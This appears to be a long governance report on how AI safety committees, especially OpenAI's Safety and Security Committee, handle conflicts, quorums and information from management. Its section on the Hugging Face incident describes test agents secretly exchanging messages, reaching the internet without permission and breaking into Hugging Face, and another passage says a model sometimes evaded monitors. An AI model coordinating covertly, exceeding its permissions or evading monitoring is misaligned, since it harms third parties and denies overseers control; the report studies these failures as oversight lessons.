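Usually the member decides first, by telling her colleagues about a possible conflict of interest and offering to withdraw. If they think she should step aside and she disagrees, someone needs the authority to exclude her. At the FDA, the agency has that authority. Its outside experts must disclose their conflicts and get the agency's clearance before taking part, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet (2007).

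The Delaware Code leaves more to the directors. A director may attend, take part and vote when the board considers a deal between the company and her own firm. One way to protect the deal from a later challenge is to disclose the important facts and have a majority of the disinterested directors approve it. A director is disinterested if she is not a party to the deal and has no interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair the objectivity" of her judgment.

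The board usually decides when its own members must step aside, and a court reviews that decision only if someone sues. Mayer Brown's *Conflicted Director, Officer, and Controlling Stockholder Transactions* (2025) describes how Delaware overhauled these rules in March 2025. At a company listed on a stock exchange, as Anthropic has been since November 2026, a court now presumes that a director is disinterested if she is not a party to the deal and the board has found that she meets the exchange's independence test. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise. Nomination by someone with a stake in the deal is not enough on its own to rebut the presumption, even though Coles and colleagues found that directors who joined under the current chief executive were weaker monitors.

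These rules may not cover release decisions. Rohrbacher, Zeberkiewicz and Uebler (2020), in *Finding Safe Harbor*, argued that Delaware adopted them only to keep deals in which directors had an interest from being automatically voidable. The 2025 changes went further, but the rules still concern dealings with insiders and their firms. Releasing a model to the public is probably not such a dealing, even if a committee member's firm is waiting to buy it. A committee's own conflict policy would then determine who steps aside. OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its policy by September 2026.

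### Does a recused member count towards the quorum?

The Delaware Code lets directors with a conflict count towards the quorum for deals with insiders. Its general rule for committees counts members without mentioning conflicts.

A recused member who stays in the room can still affect the result, because a committee normally decides by a majority of the members present. Suppose two members of a five-person committee recuse themselves. If both stay, a decision takes three votes, so the other three members must all agree. If both leave, three members are present and two votes are enough.

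Maryland's courts have taken a stricter view of quorums. The Maryland Court of Special Appeals (1978) recounted an earlier case about a furniture company with five directors, two of whom had died. A third had become the company's receiver and so could not act for it. The three survivors met and signed a bond, but the state's highest court held that they lacked a quorum because the receiver did not count toward it.

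A Delaware company can get a similar result by writing a stricter quorum into its own rules. This prevents one or two members from deciding for a committee of five, but it also makes the committee easier to disable.

### A hypothetical committee

A hypothetical committee has five seats and needs three voting members present. Each member can attend an urgent meeting 90% of the time, independently of the others. With all five members available, at least three can attend 99% of the time. With four available, this falls to 95%. With one vacancy and one recusal, all three remaining members must attend, which happens 73% of the time (0.9³). Losing the second member therefore reduces the chance of a quorum by about 22 percentage points, compared with about four for the first.

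Losing one member also makes ties possible when all four remaining members attend. If they split two to two, the default rule determines whether the model is released or has to wait. If each member approves 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, as assumed earlier, four members would split evenly on 26% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones.

The table combines absences and ties. A majority of the members present decides, and the default rule applies if they tie or too few attend.

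| Members able to vote | Committee can act | Dangerous models released if releases wait for approval | Dangerous models released if releases go ahead by default | Safe models held up if releases wait for approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five | 99% | 14% | 23% | 3% |
| Four | 95% | 12% | 34% | 9% |
| Three | 73% | 16% | 43% | 29% |
| Two | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If releases wait for approval, losing two members barely changes the share of dangerous models released, but the committee holds up far more safe ones. If releases go ahead by default, losing two members nearly doubles that share. In practice, several members may also be absent at once, for example over a holiday, so even a full committee could be less than 99% reliable.

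In 1992, a company called Hoover asked a zoning board in Nashville for permission to build a stone-processing plant. The board had seven seats and needed four votes to grant or deny a permit. One seat was vacant because a member had resigned, and another member recused himself because he was Hoover's president. Two of the remaining five abstained because they thought the president should have resigned from the board, and a third also abstained. The other two voted against the permit. Neither side had four votes, which the city treated as a denial.

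Four of the five members present had said that the company met the legal requirements. In *Hoover Inc. v. Metro Board of Zoning Appeals*, the Tennessee Court of Appeals reversed the denial of the permit. It treated the abstentions as votes against the permit because the three members knew that abstaining would block it. It also held that the two members had acted illegally by telling their colleague that they would abstain unless he resigned, since the rules required him only to stay out of the case.

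A member of an AI safety committee could use the same tactic. If releases went ahead by default, a member who believed a model was dangerous but did not want to confront the chief executive could abstain and so allow its release.

### When most of the board has a conflict

Delaware companies face a more extreme version of the problem when a stockholder sues on the company's behalf and most of its directors are accused. Those directors can't fairly decide whether the company should pursue the case, so the board can give the decision to a special litigation committee of one or more directors with no stake in the case. The two Stanford professors in the Oracle case served as such a committee.

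The Delaware Supreme Court set the rules for these committees in *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981). It reasoned that the difficulty was "one of member disqualification, not the absence of power in the board", so the board could still delegate its power to members who had no conflict. The Delaware Court of Chancery explained in a 2023 ruling on the energy company Baker Hughes that a committee that wants to end a lawsuit must first show that it was independent, investigated reasonably and in good faith, and had reasonable grounds for its conclusions. If it does, the judge can end the case or first decide independently whether ending it would serve the company.

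Courts are stricter when the committee has only one member. In *Lewis v. Fuqua* (1985), a stockholder accused the chief executive of Fuqua Industries, J.B. Fuqua, and other insiders of buying shares that the company should have had the chance to buy. The board asked one director, Terry Sanford, to investigate. Sanford was a former governor of North Carolina and the president of Duke University. He had been on the board at the time of the purchases and was a defendant himself. He had also had political and financial dealings with Fuqua, who was a Duke trustee and, together with the company, had recently pledged the university $10 million.

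Sanford spent four and a half months on the investigation and recommended dismissing the case. The judge called the investigation thorough and did not find that Sanford had acted improperly. But he wrote that a sole member should "like Caesar's wife, be above reproach". He refused to dismiss the case because Sanford's ties left his independence in doubt and his conclusions lacked a reasonable basis.

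Potter Anderson's *Sutherland v. Sutherland* (2008) explains that the standard is stricter because a sole member is less protected from the influence of interested colleagues. Nobody can outvote a sole member, either. In the earlier example of a five-member committee, one member with a tie as strong as a seat on a drug company's advisory board raised the share of dangerous models released from 16% to 26%. If that member decided alone, the same tie would raise it from 30% to 68%.

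A committee with only one member can still meet the standard. At Baker Hughes, Gregory Ebel joined the board after the disputed deals and investigated them alone for nine months, holding 17 formal meetings. During that time he exchanged several emails with the board's chairman, who was himself under investigation. Some were about the possible arrival of new directors, one of whom might have joined Ebel's committee. The Court of Chancery said some of the messages should not have been sent, but it found that none dealt with the substance of the case and accepted his recommendation to end the lawsuit. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling in *In re Baker Hughes, a GE Company, Derivative Litigation* (2024). Sidley's *Don’t Go It Alone?* (2023) describes another one-member committee that met the standard in November 2023.

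Other rules require a committee to have at least two people. North Carolina requires this of committees that seek to end such lawsuits, according to Robinson Bradshaw. Delaware requires it when a committee approves a deal with an insider because most of the board has a conflict.

When a litigation committee has only one member, a judge reviews that member's decision before it takes effect, and the lawsuit can wait. In the Baker Hughes case, more than four years passed between the start of the committee's work and the final ruling. The last unconflicted member of an AI safety committee would not face such a review, and the committee may have only days to decide.

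### Waivers for drug experts

The FDA often wants advice from people whom a strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude, because the experts who know a drug best may have worked for its maker. It can grant a waiver that lets an expert take part despite a financial conflict.

Congress tightened the conflict-of-interest rules for FDA advisory committees in 2007. Williams (2009), in *FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest*, traced the change to negative publicity about the agency's process. The law barred members from meetings that could affect their financial interests, unless the FDA granted a waiver because the committee needed their expertise. It also required the agency to cut the number of waivers by 25% by 2012. Pink Sheet reported at the time that drug committees averaged more than two participants with conflicts per meeting. Draft FDA guidance also proposed allowing conflicts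 only up to $50,000, which could have excluded many serving members.

The FDA then struggled to fill seats. Vacancy rates reached 24% in the 2012 fiscal year, according to Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*. On a committee of five, that would be slightly more than one empty seat. Congress removed the limits on waivers that year, partly undoing its own reform. The FDA later issued six waivers for a single three-day meeting on cancer drugs.

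The limits were probably not the only cause of the vacancies. Pink Sheet's *Conflict Over Conflicts* called recruitment a persistent challenge that had worsened since the rules tightened, and said the FDA had made some progress in filling seats even before Congress loosened the rules. But the episode suggests that a strict rule can exclude conflicted members and leave their seats empty. The FDA can tolerate vacancies better than an AI company's committee can, because its panels are larger and only give advice. If a panel can't meet, the agency can still decide.

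### Necessity and alternates

Sometimes everyone who could decide has a conflict of interest. The rule of necessity, a common-law doctrine, then allows a person with a conflict to decide, because otherwise nobody could. The US Supreme Court relied on it in 1980 to rule on federal judges' pay, in which every justice had a financial interest. The rule would let a safety committee keep working in that situation, but it would also allow the votes that recusal is supposed to prevent.

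Under Delaware's rules on deals with insiders, a majority of the directors who have no conflict can approve a deal, even if those directors are too few for a quorum.

Delaware also lets a board name alternates in advance, who are directors that can replace absent or disqualified committee members. A company's bylaws can let the remaining qualified members choose a substitute for a meeting if they agree unanimously. Without such an arrangement, a member can't send someone in her place. Laster noted in the *Applied Energetics* case that directors can't act by proxy, because each director's colleagues are entitled to that director's personal judgment.

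Alternates must also be directors, which limits their usefulness at OpenAI. The SSC appears to have five members, which would leave six directors of the OpenAI Foundation as possible substitutes. By Not For Private Gain's count, five of those six, including Sam Altman, have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, so an alternate could easily have a worse conflict than the member she replaced.

A board that wants to bring in an outsider may have to make that person a director first. In *Obeid v. Hogan* (2016), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a retired federal judge who was not a director could not serve as the sole member of litigation committees at two companies, one of which had modelled its governance on a corporation's.

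### Paul Christiano's two roles

When Christiano joined the SSC in September 2026, he also worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced AI models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, and described his government job in the past tense. But the OpenAI Foundation says he is a director only of the nonprofit and still a senior adviser at CAISI.

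The two roles conflict because CAISI may test models whose release Christiano helps to decide. The Foundation announced that in his government role at CAISI he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal from evaluations covers other companies' models too, perhaps because a harsh or lenient report on a rival could also affect OpenAI.

OpenAI's committee therefore kept his vote, while the government lost his help with evaluations, which he had worked on at CAISI and its predecessor. How much the government's loss matters depends on how many of his colleagues there can do the same work. If he had recused himself at OpenAI instead, CAISI would have kept his expertise, but he might have missed the SSC's most important decisions. In the hypothetical committee above, losing one of the five members would reduce the chance of being able to act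 from 99% to 95%. The SSC would also have lost one of its few AI researchers.

The law probably favoured his choice. Federal ethics rules generally bar government employees from working on matters that affect the finances of an organisation on whose board they sit, but Delaware law has no rule requiring a director to step aside because of a government job.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". CAISI's evaluations are one of the few ways outsiders can get such results, and he can no longer work on them.

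## How much does the committee know that management has not told it?

Even a fully staffed committee with no conflicts of interest bases its votes mostly on what executives tell it. Economic research suggests that a stricter committee can end up knowing less.

### Why a stricter board may know less

Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, modelled a board that both advises a chief executive and monitors him. Events in the model happen in this order:

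1. Stockholders choose how independent the board will be.
2. The chief executive, who knows more than the board and wants somewhat different projects from the stockholders, decides whether to share his information.
3. The board decides how closely to monitor him. Closer monitoring makes it likelier that the board takes over the decision.
4. If the board takes over, it chooses the project. Otherwise the chief executive chooses, with the board's advice.

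A chief executive who shares information with the board gets better advice, but also makes it easier for the board to overrule him. An independent board monitors him more closely, so he may withhold information that he would share with a friendly one. Stockholders can therefore do better with a friendlier board.

Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model that is in fact dangerous. The release is worth 10 to him, or 13 with the board's advice, and nothing if the board blocks it. If he shares what he knows, a lenient board blocks the release 20% of the time and a strict one 60%. If he doesn't, either board blocks it 5% of the time. In the last row of the table, the release is blocked by default unless the board approves it, and a poorly informed board refuses 70% of the time.

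| Board | His expected gain if he shares | His expected gain if he withholds | What he does | Dangerous releases blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 10.4 | 9.5 | Shares | 20% |
| Strict | 5.2 | 9.5 | Withholds | 5% |
| Strict, and must approve | 5.2 | 3.0 | Shares | 60% |

In this example, the strict board stops fewer dangerous releases than the lenient one unless a release has to wait for its approval. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gives executives little advice that they couldn't get elsewhere, so its right to approve releases is probably their main reason to be open with it. Zico Kolter testified that the committee caused delays by asking for more data, which suggests that this right does get it information.

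The economist Paul Milgrom argued in 1981 that a seller has a reason to disclose everything if buyers assume the worst about anything left out. But this works only if the buyer knows what the seller could have disclosed and the seller can't lie. A committee can ask for a missing biosecurity test because it knows that such tests exist, but it can't easily ask about a strange event during testing that nobody has reported to it.

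Evidence from ordinary companies partly supports the model. *Costs and benefits of friendly boards during mergers and acquisitions* (Schmidt, 2015) found that social ties between directors and the chief executive were associated with better market reactions to acquisitions when the company needed advice, and worse reactions when it needed monitoring. A safety committee mainly monitors, so this finding offers little support for appointing the chief executive's friends to it.

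Outside directors are sometimes well informed. *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (Ravina and Sapienza, 2010) compares the profits that independent directors and executives made by trading their own company's shares. Independent directors who bought shares did much better than the market and only slightly worse than the executives. Those on audit committees did better than other independent directors, so a seat on a specialised committee may bring useful knowledge. But the gap between directors and executives was wider at companies with the weakest governance, and directors who know that profits will rise may still not know that a model misbehaved in a test.

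### When information is costly

In *When are outside directors effective?* (2010), Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas tested whether outside directors do better at companies that outsiders can easily understand. They used American rules from the early 2000s that forced some companies to add outside directors. Companies usually choose their own boards, and how well they are already doing may affect whom they choose. Studying forced changes reduces this problem.

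The study used three measures of how hard it was for outsiders to get information about a company: how many stock analysts followed it, how much their profit forecasts differed, and how wrong those forecasts were. On average, adding outside directors made little difference to performance, but it improved performance at companies where information was easy to get and worsened it where information was hard to get. Companies seemed to know this, because those where information was easy to get tended to have more outsiders on their boards.

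A frontier AI developer is probably among the companies that are hardest for outsiders to learn about. Its most important safety evidence is technical, confidential and soon out of date, and stock analysts don't forecast whether a model will escape a test environment. If the result applies to AI companies, their outside directors should be less effective than those at, say, a supermarket chain.

But the researchers measured profits and share values, which are a poor guide to safety. How easily directors can inform themselves also depends on their expertise. Kolter and Paul Christiano can understand a test report that would mean little to a banker, so appointing AI researchers may do more to inform the committee than appointing additional outsiders, provided that the researchers receive the reports.

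### The legal duty to find out

Delaware law requires directors to make some effort to learn about serious dangers. Under a standard dating from the 1996 *Caremark* case, they can be liable if they never tried to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and consciously ignored what they learned from it.

For years, stockholders rarely got such cases past the first stage. That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. According to the complaint, management had received several reports of contamination in earlier years, but the board's minutes gave no sign that the directors had heard of them. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it.

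The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed. Chief Justice Leo Strine, who had earlier ruled on the Stanford professors in the Oracle case, wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for monitoring the company's central risks. For a company that makes only ice cream, food safety is such a risk. It wasn't enough that managers followed food safety regulations or sometimes briefed the board on operations.

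In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The stockholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss it, and had no system for bringing employees' safety complaints to the directors. In June 2018, for example, a senior manager at the 737 factory warned an executive that schedule pressure and exhausted workers were creating safety risks, but nothing required the executive to pass the warning to the board.

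After the first crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the directors that the aircraft was safe. The judge, Morgan Zurn, found that the complaint supported a reasonable inference that the board had treated the crash largely as a public relations problem. She allowed the main claim against the directors to go ahead, and they settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Neither the Blue Bell nor the Boeing ruling decided whether the allegations were true.

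An AI company's directors would find it hard to deny that model safety is a central risk. But their duty to oversee it is fairly easy to meet, because courts ask whether directors tried in good faith, not whether the oversight system worked. As evidence that they tried, OpenAI's directors can cite the SSC, and Anthropic's can cite their board's safety and risk committee. Directors also can't be faulted for consciously ignoring a warning that never reached them. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery partly closed this gap by holding that executives have a duty of oversight too, which includes reporting serious warning signs to their superiors or the board.

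### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

OpenAI's earlier board had no safety committee of this kind. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, later said on a podcast that the board was not told in advance about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

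Altman replied that he significantly disagreed with her recollection, and that he had talked with the board about release plans. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and the model behind it was already available to software developers. Management may therefore have thought the launch too minor to report. But that would mean the company had no rule about which launches to report to the board.

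A second dispute, described in *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), concerned a joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review important releases. In late 2022, OpenAI's directors were discussing three new features for GPT-4, and Altman told them that the joint board had approved all three. Toner asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one.

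Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting. An OpenAI employee told one of the outside directors about it in a hallway afterward. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that its search engine, Bing, had mixed in results from an early version of the model without the joint board's prior review.

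OpenAI's main answer to the former directors is an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had concluded Altman was dismissed because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That conclusion is about why the directors acted, so it doesn't settle whether each briefing was accurate. OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation.

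The GPT-4 features are the stronger example because Toner could check Altman's statement against documents. Asking for the record of every approval therefore seems an easy safeguard. The India test would have been harder to catch because the directors didn't know to ask about it.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They were running as agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain.

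The timeline below draws on the campaign's September report and on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also uses Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), two news reports about OpenAI's technical findings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
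| --- | --- | --- |
| May 12 | Agents began leaving each other messages | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| Late May | An agent used the improvised message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | One internal team |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity | On-call staff, who decided that the test could continue |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashed an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident | The leaders handling it knew of the crash but not of the message board |
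| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | The staff running them |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face on a large scale | Nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | The public, though not that OpenAI's models were responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI still did not know that its own models were responsible |
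| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate and connect its models to the attack | OpenAI's security team |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role | The SSC, at the latest |

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* cited a Reuters report that the company had learned of the breach only after Hugging Face's public post. The dates fit both accounts, because OpenAI's alert came three days after the post.

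It is not public whether the SSC knew about any of the earlier warnings. OpenAI wrote on July 21 that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new controls and that the committee was overseeing the company's review. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose what the committee heard before then and what it did in response.

The incident differs from Adams and Ferreira's model because there is no public evidence that senior executives hid the warnings. The people who saw the most important signs apparently didn't recognise them or didn't pass them on. A right to management's information doesn't help a committee learn what management has missed. Even if OpenAI's leaders had told the SSC everything they knew on July 5, the committee would not have learned about the message board.

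Warnings can easily get lost before they reach the committee. Suppose a warning has to pass from a test team to its manager, then to the head of safety, the chief executive and the committee. If each of these four handovers passes on 80% of the warnings, only 41% reach the committee.

The SSC's approval right may not have helped much here either. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so the committee had no release to approve. OpenAI has not explained which internal tests, if any, the committee must approve.

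OpenAI admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, and that some signals should have triggered an earlier response. It had software that could check the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on the tests involved. The company estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

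OpenAI now requires such monitoring for tests of its most capable models that can use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a test. A committee of part-time directors would have been too slow to respond within 30 minutes, but it could have asked in the spring whether the monitors covered every dangerous test.

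### Who helps the SSC find out?

A director with another job can't read the raw evidence from an incident like this. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At ten seconds each, reading them once would take about 194 hours, or almost five working weeks. The SSC therefore needs someone to select and explain what matters.

The Not For Private Gain campaign knew of no such staff, although the OpenAI Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The restructuring agreements require the commercial company to provide the Foundation with staff and resources free of charge, under an unpublished contract. The campaign rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point. Any staff the company supplies might also hesitate to tell the committee bad news about their employer.

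The committee's knowledge of severe risks also depends on how OpenAI organises its safety work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for areas such as biology and hacking.

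OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It said its research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report, but in both accounts responsibility is divided by subject.

Dividing the work could improve it if an expert leads each area. But no one may be clearly responsible for a danger that involves several areas, unless Jain or her staff combine the information from each. If the SSC hears mostly from Jain, it depends on her summary. It could reduce that dependence by also talking to the leaders of each area.

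### The dismissed researchers

Employees can tell directors things that executives leave out, as the hallway conversation about the India test showed. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of whether employees would still feel free to do so.

OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The three published a letter to the SSC, the company's Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and they described each case:

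- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies in his contacts with METR, while the company was still developing rules for such an investigation.
- Balesni had worked with people at other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable. He had discussed this work with OpenAI board members and top executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

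They also denied leaking information to the press about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor.

OpenAI gave a different account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR.

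OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company with valuable secrets can have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles them. But whichever account is right, other employees who don't know what the three were accused of doing may avoid contacts that are allowed, including those with directors.

The letter gave the SSC an account that didn't come from management. But the researchers who wrote it had already lost their jobs and their access to OpenAI's systems, so they could no longer look up new evidence for the committee. The SSC is better placed than the public to settle the dispute, because it can ask OpenAI for the investigation's findings and interview the researchers.

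### Outside evaluators as a second source

An outside evaluator can help a committee most when it finds dangers that management would miss or leave out. Suppose management tells the committee about half of all serious dangers, and an evaluator independently finds 40%. The committee then hears about 70% of them. If the evaluator reads only what management has written, it will mostly find the same dangers, and the share the committee hears about will stay much closer to 50%.

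METR had direct access to evidence when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, but only for a limited question. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Except where the investigators noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

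Forlini reported that the investigators focused on what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, the period OpenAI asked them to examine. The staff's observations in May and the decision to continue the test on June 27 came earlier. The investigation was therefore a good source on the agents' behaviour but not on who at OpenAI had missed the warnings or passed them on, which the SSC would need to know to judge management.

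METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of a report on the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 could sabotage people's work, and then a revised version that Anthropic had sent it. In May, METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of another Anthropic report, and expected the company to change the public version accordingly. Anthropic was evidently willing to revise its reports during METR's reviews.

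METR's later reviews had very different levels of access:

| Review | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 20, on misaligned models | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| November 5, on AI-automated research | The internal report and extensive other private data | Could redact private information, and removed most of the key evidence from the main assessment |

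In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and had less confidence in the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A trustee who had read only the public version would have had too favourable a picture of the monitoring.

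Anthropic then gave METR much more access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the company announced on October 15 that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. It also provided computers and a workspace, and gave up any veto over publishing their risk analysis.

METR used its greater access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research leaves less time to find and fix safety problems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

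METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A board should hear about disagreements like this, because the company's judgment of whether its models have crossed a threshold affects which precautions it takes.

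The public can't check most of the reasoning behind the acceleration estimate. METR disclosed that Anthropic, wanting to avoid helping other AI developers move faster, had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and reveal whether they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, which they often can't tell from a company's own report.

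Anthropic's reason for the redactions applies much less to its own directors and trustees, who could read the full evidence in confidence. Reading it would be especially useful when the trust has to approve a Risk Report, since none of its four trustees is mainly an AI researcher. They could also question METR's staff without Anthropic's executives in the room.

Evaluators also depend on companies for access. METR needs Anthropic's and OpenAI's permission to return, which could make it reluctant to criticise them, although its reviews so far have been fairly blunt. Management usually chooses what an evaluator examines. If the SSC had set the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, it could have asked METR to start in May.

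## When a board has said no, did the decision hold?

A committee that has the facts and the votes still needs the company to obey it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has never met resistance, according to its chair. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the decision was reversed within days.

### The SSC's two delays

Zico Kolter testified on May 12, 2026, in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He also said that many other models were late because the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

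Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. It is also unclear what the company had to fix, and whether "sort of formally" means that the members voted and, if so, how. Management may also have wanted more time.

Kolter spoke under oath, but his testimony also helped OpenAI defend its commitment to its mission. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict doesn't show how well the committee works.

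Two delays are also too few to show that management would always comply. If it obeyed only half of the committee's requests, it would still obey two in a row 25% of the time. Short delays are easier to accept, and a company that agrees to an extra week of testing might resist a six-month halt while a rival takes its customers.

### Did the committee clear Astra?

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

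Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, wrote that the SSC has the final say on releases such as Astra. If so, the committee must have cleared Astra by its release on September 3. But OpenAI did not mention the committee in any of the three posts it published about Astra's safety between August 7 and September 3. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* disclosed that the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of another model, o1.

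Astra's test results gave the committee reasons to approve the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, models were given very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

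But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for catching misbehaviour. The model sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to.

The committee also lacked a written standard to judge these results against. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the Preparedness Framework set no specific safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient before it published the new version of the framework. The SSC could have insisted on seeing the standard first, but nothing public shows whether it did.

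Paul Christiano had no vote on Astra, since he joined the committee about a week after the release. If its other members had not changed since 2024, four people made the decision.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he quit that day. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples.

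Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board, and it learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the board to reinstate him. On Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. He replaced Mira Murati, whom the board had given the job two days earlier.

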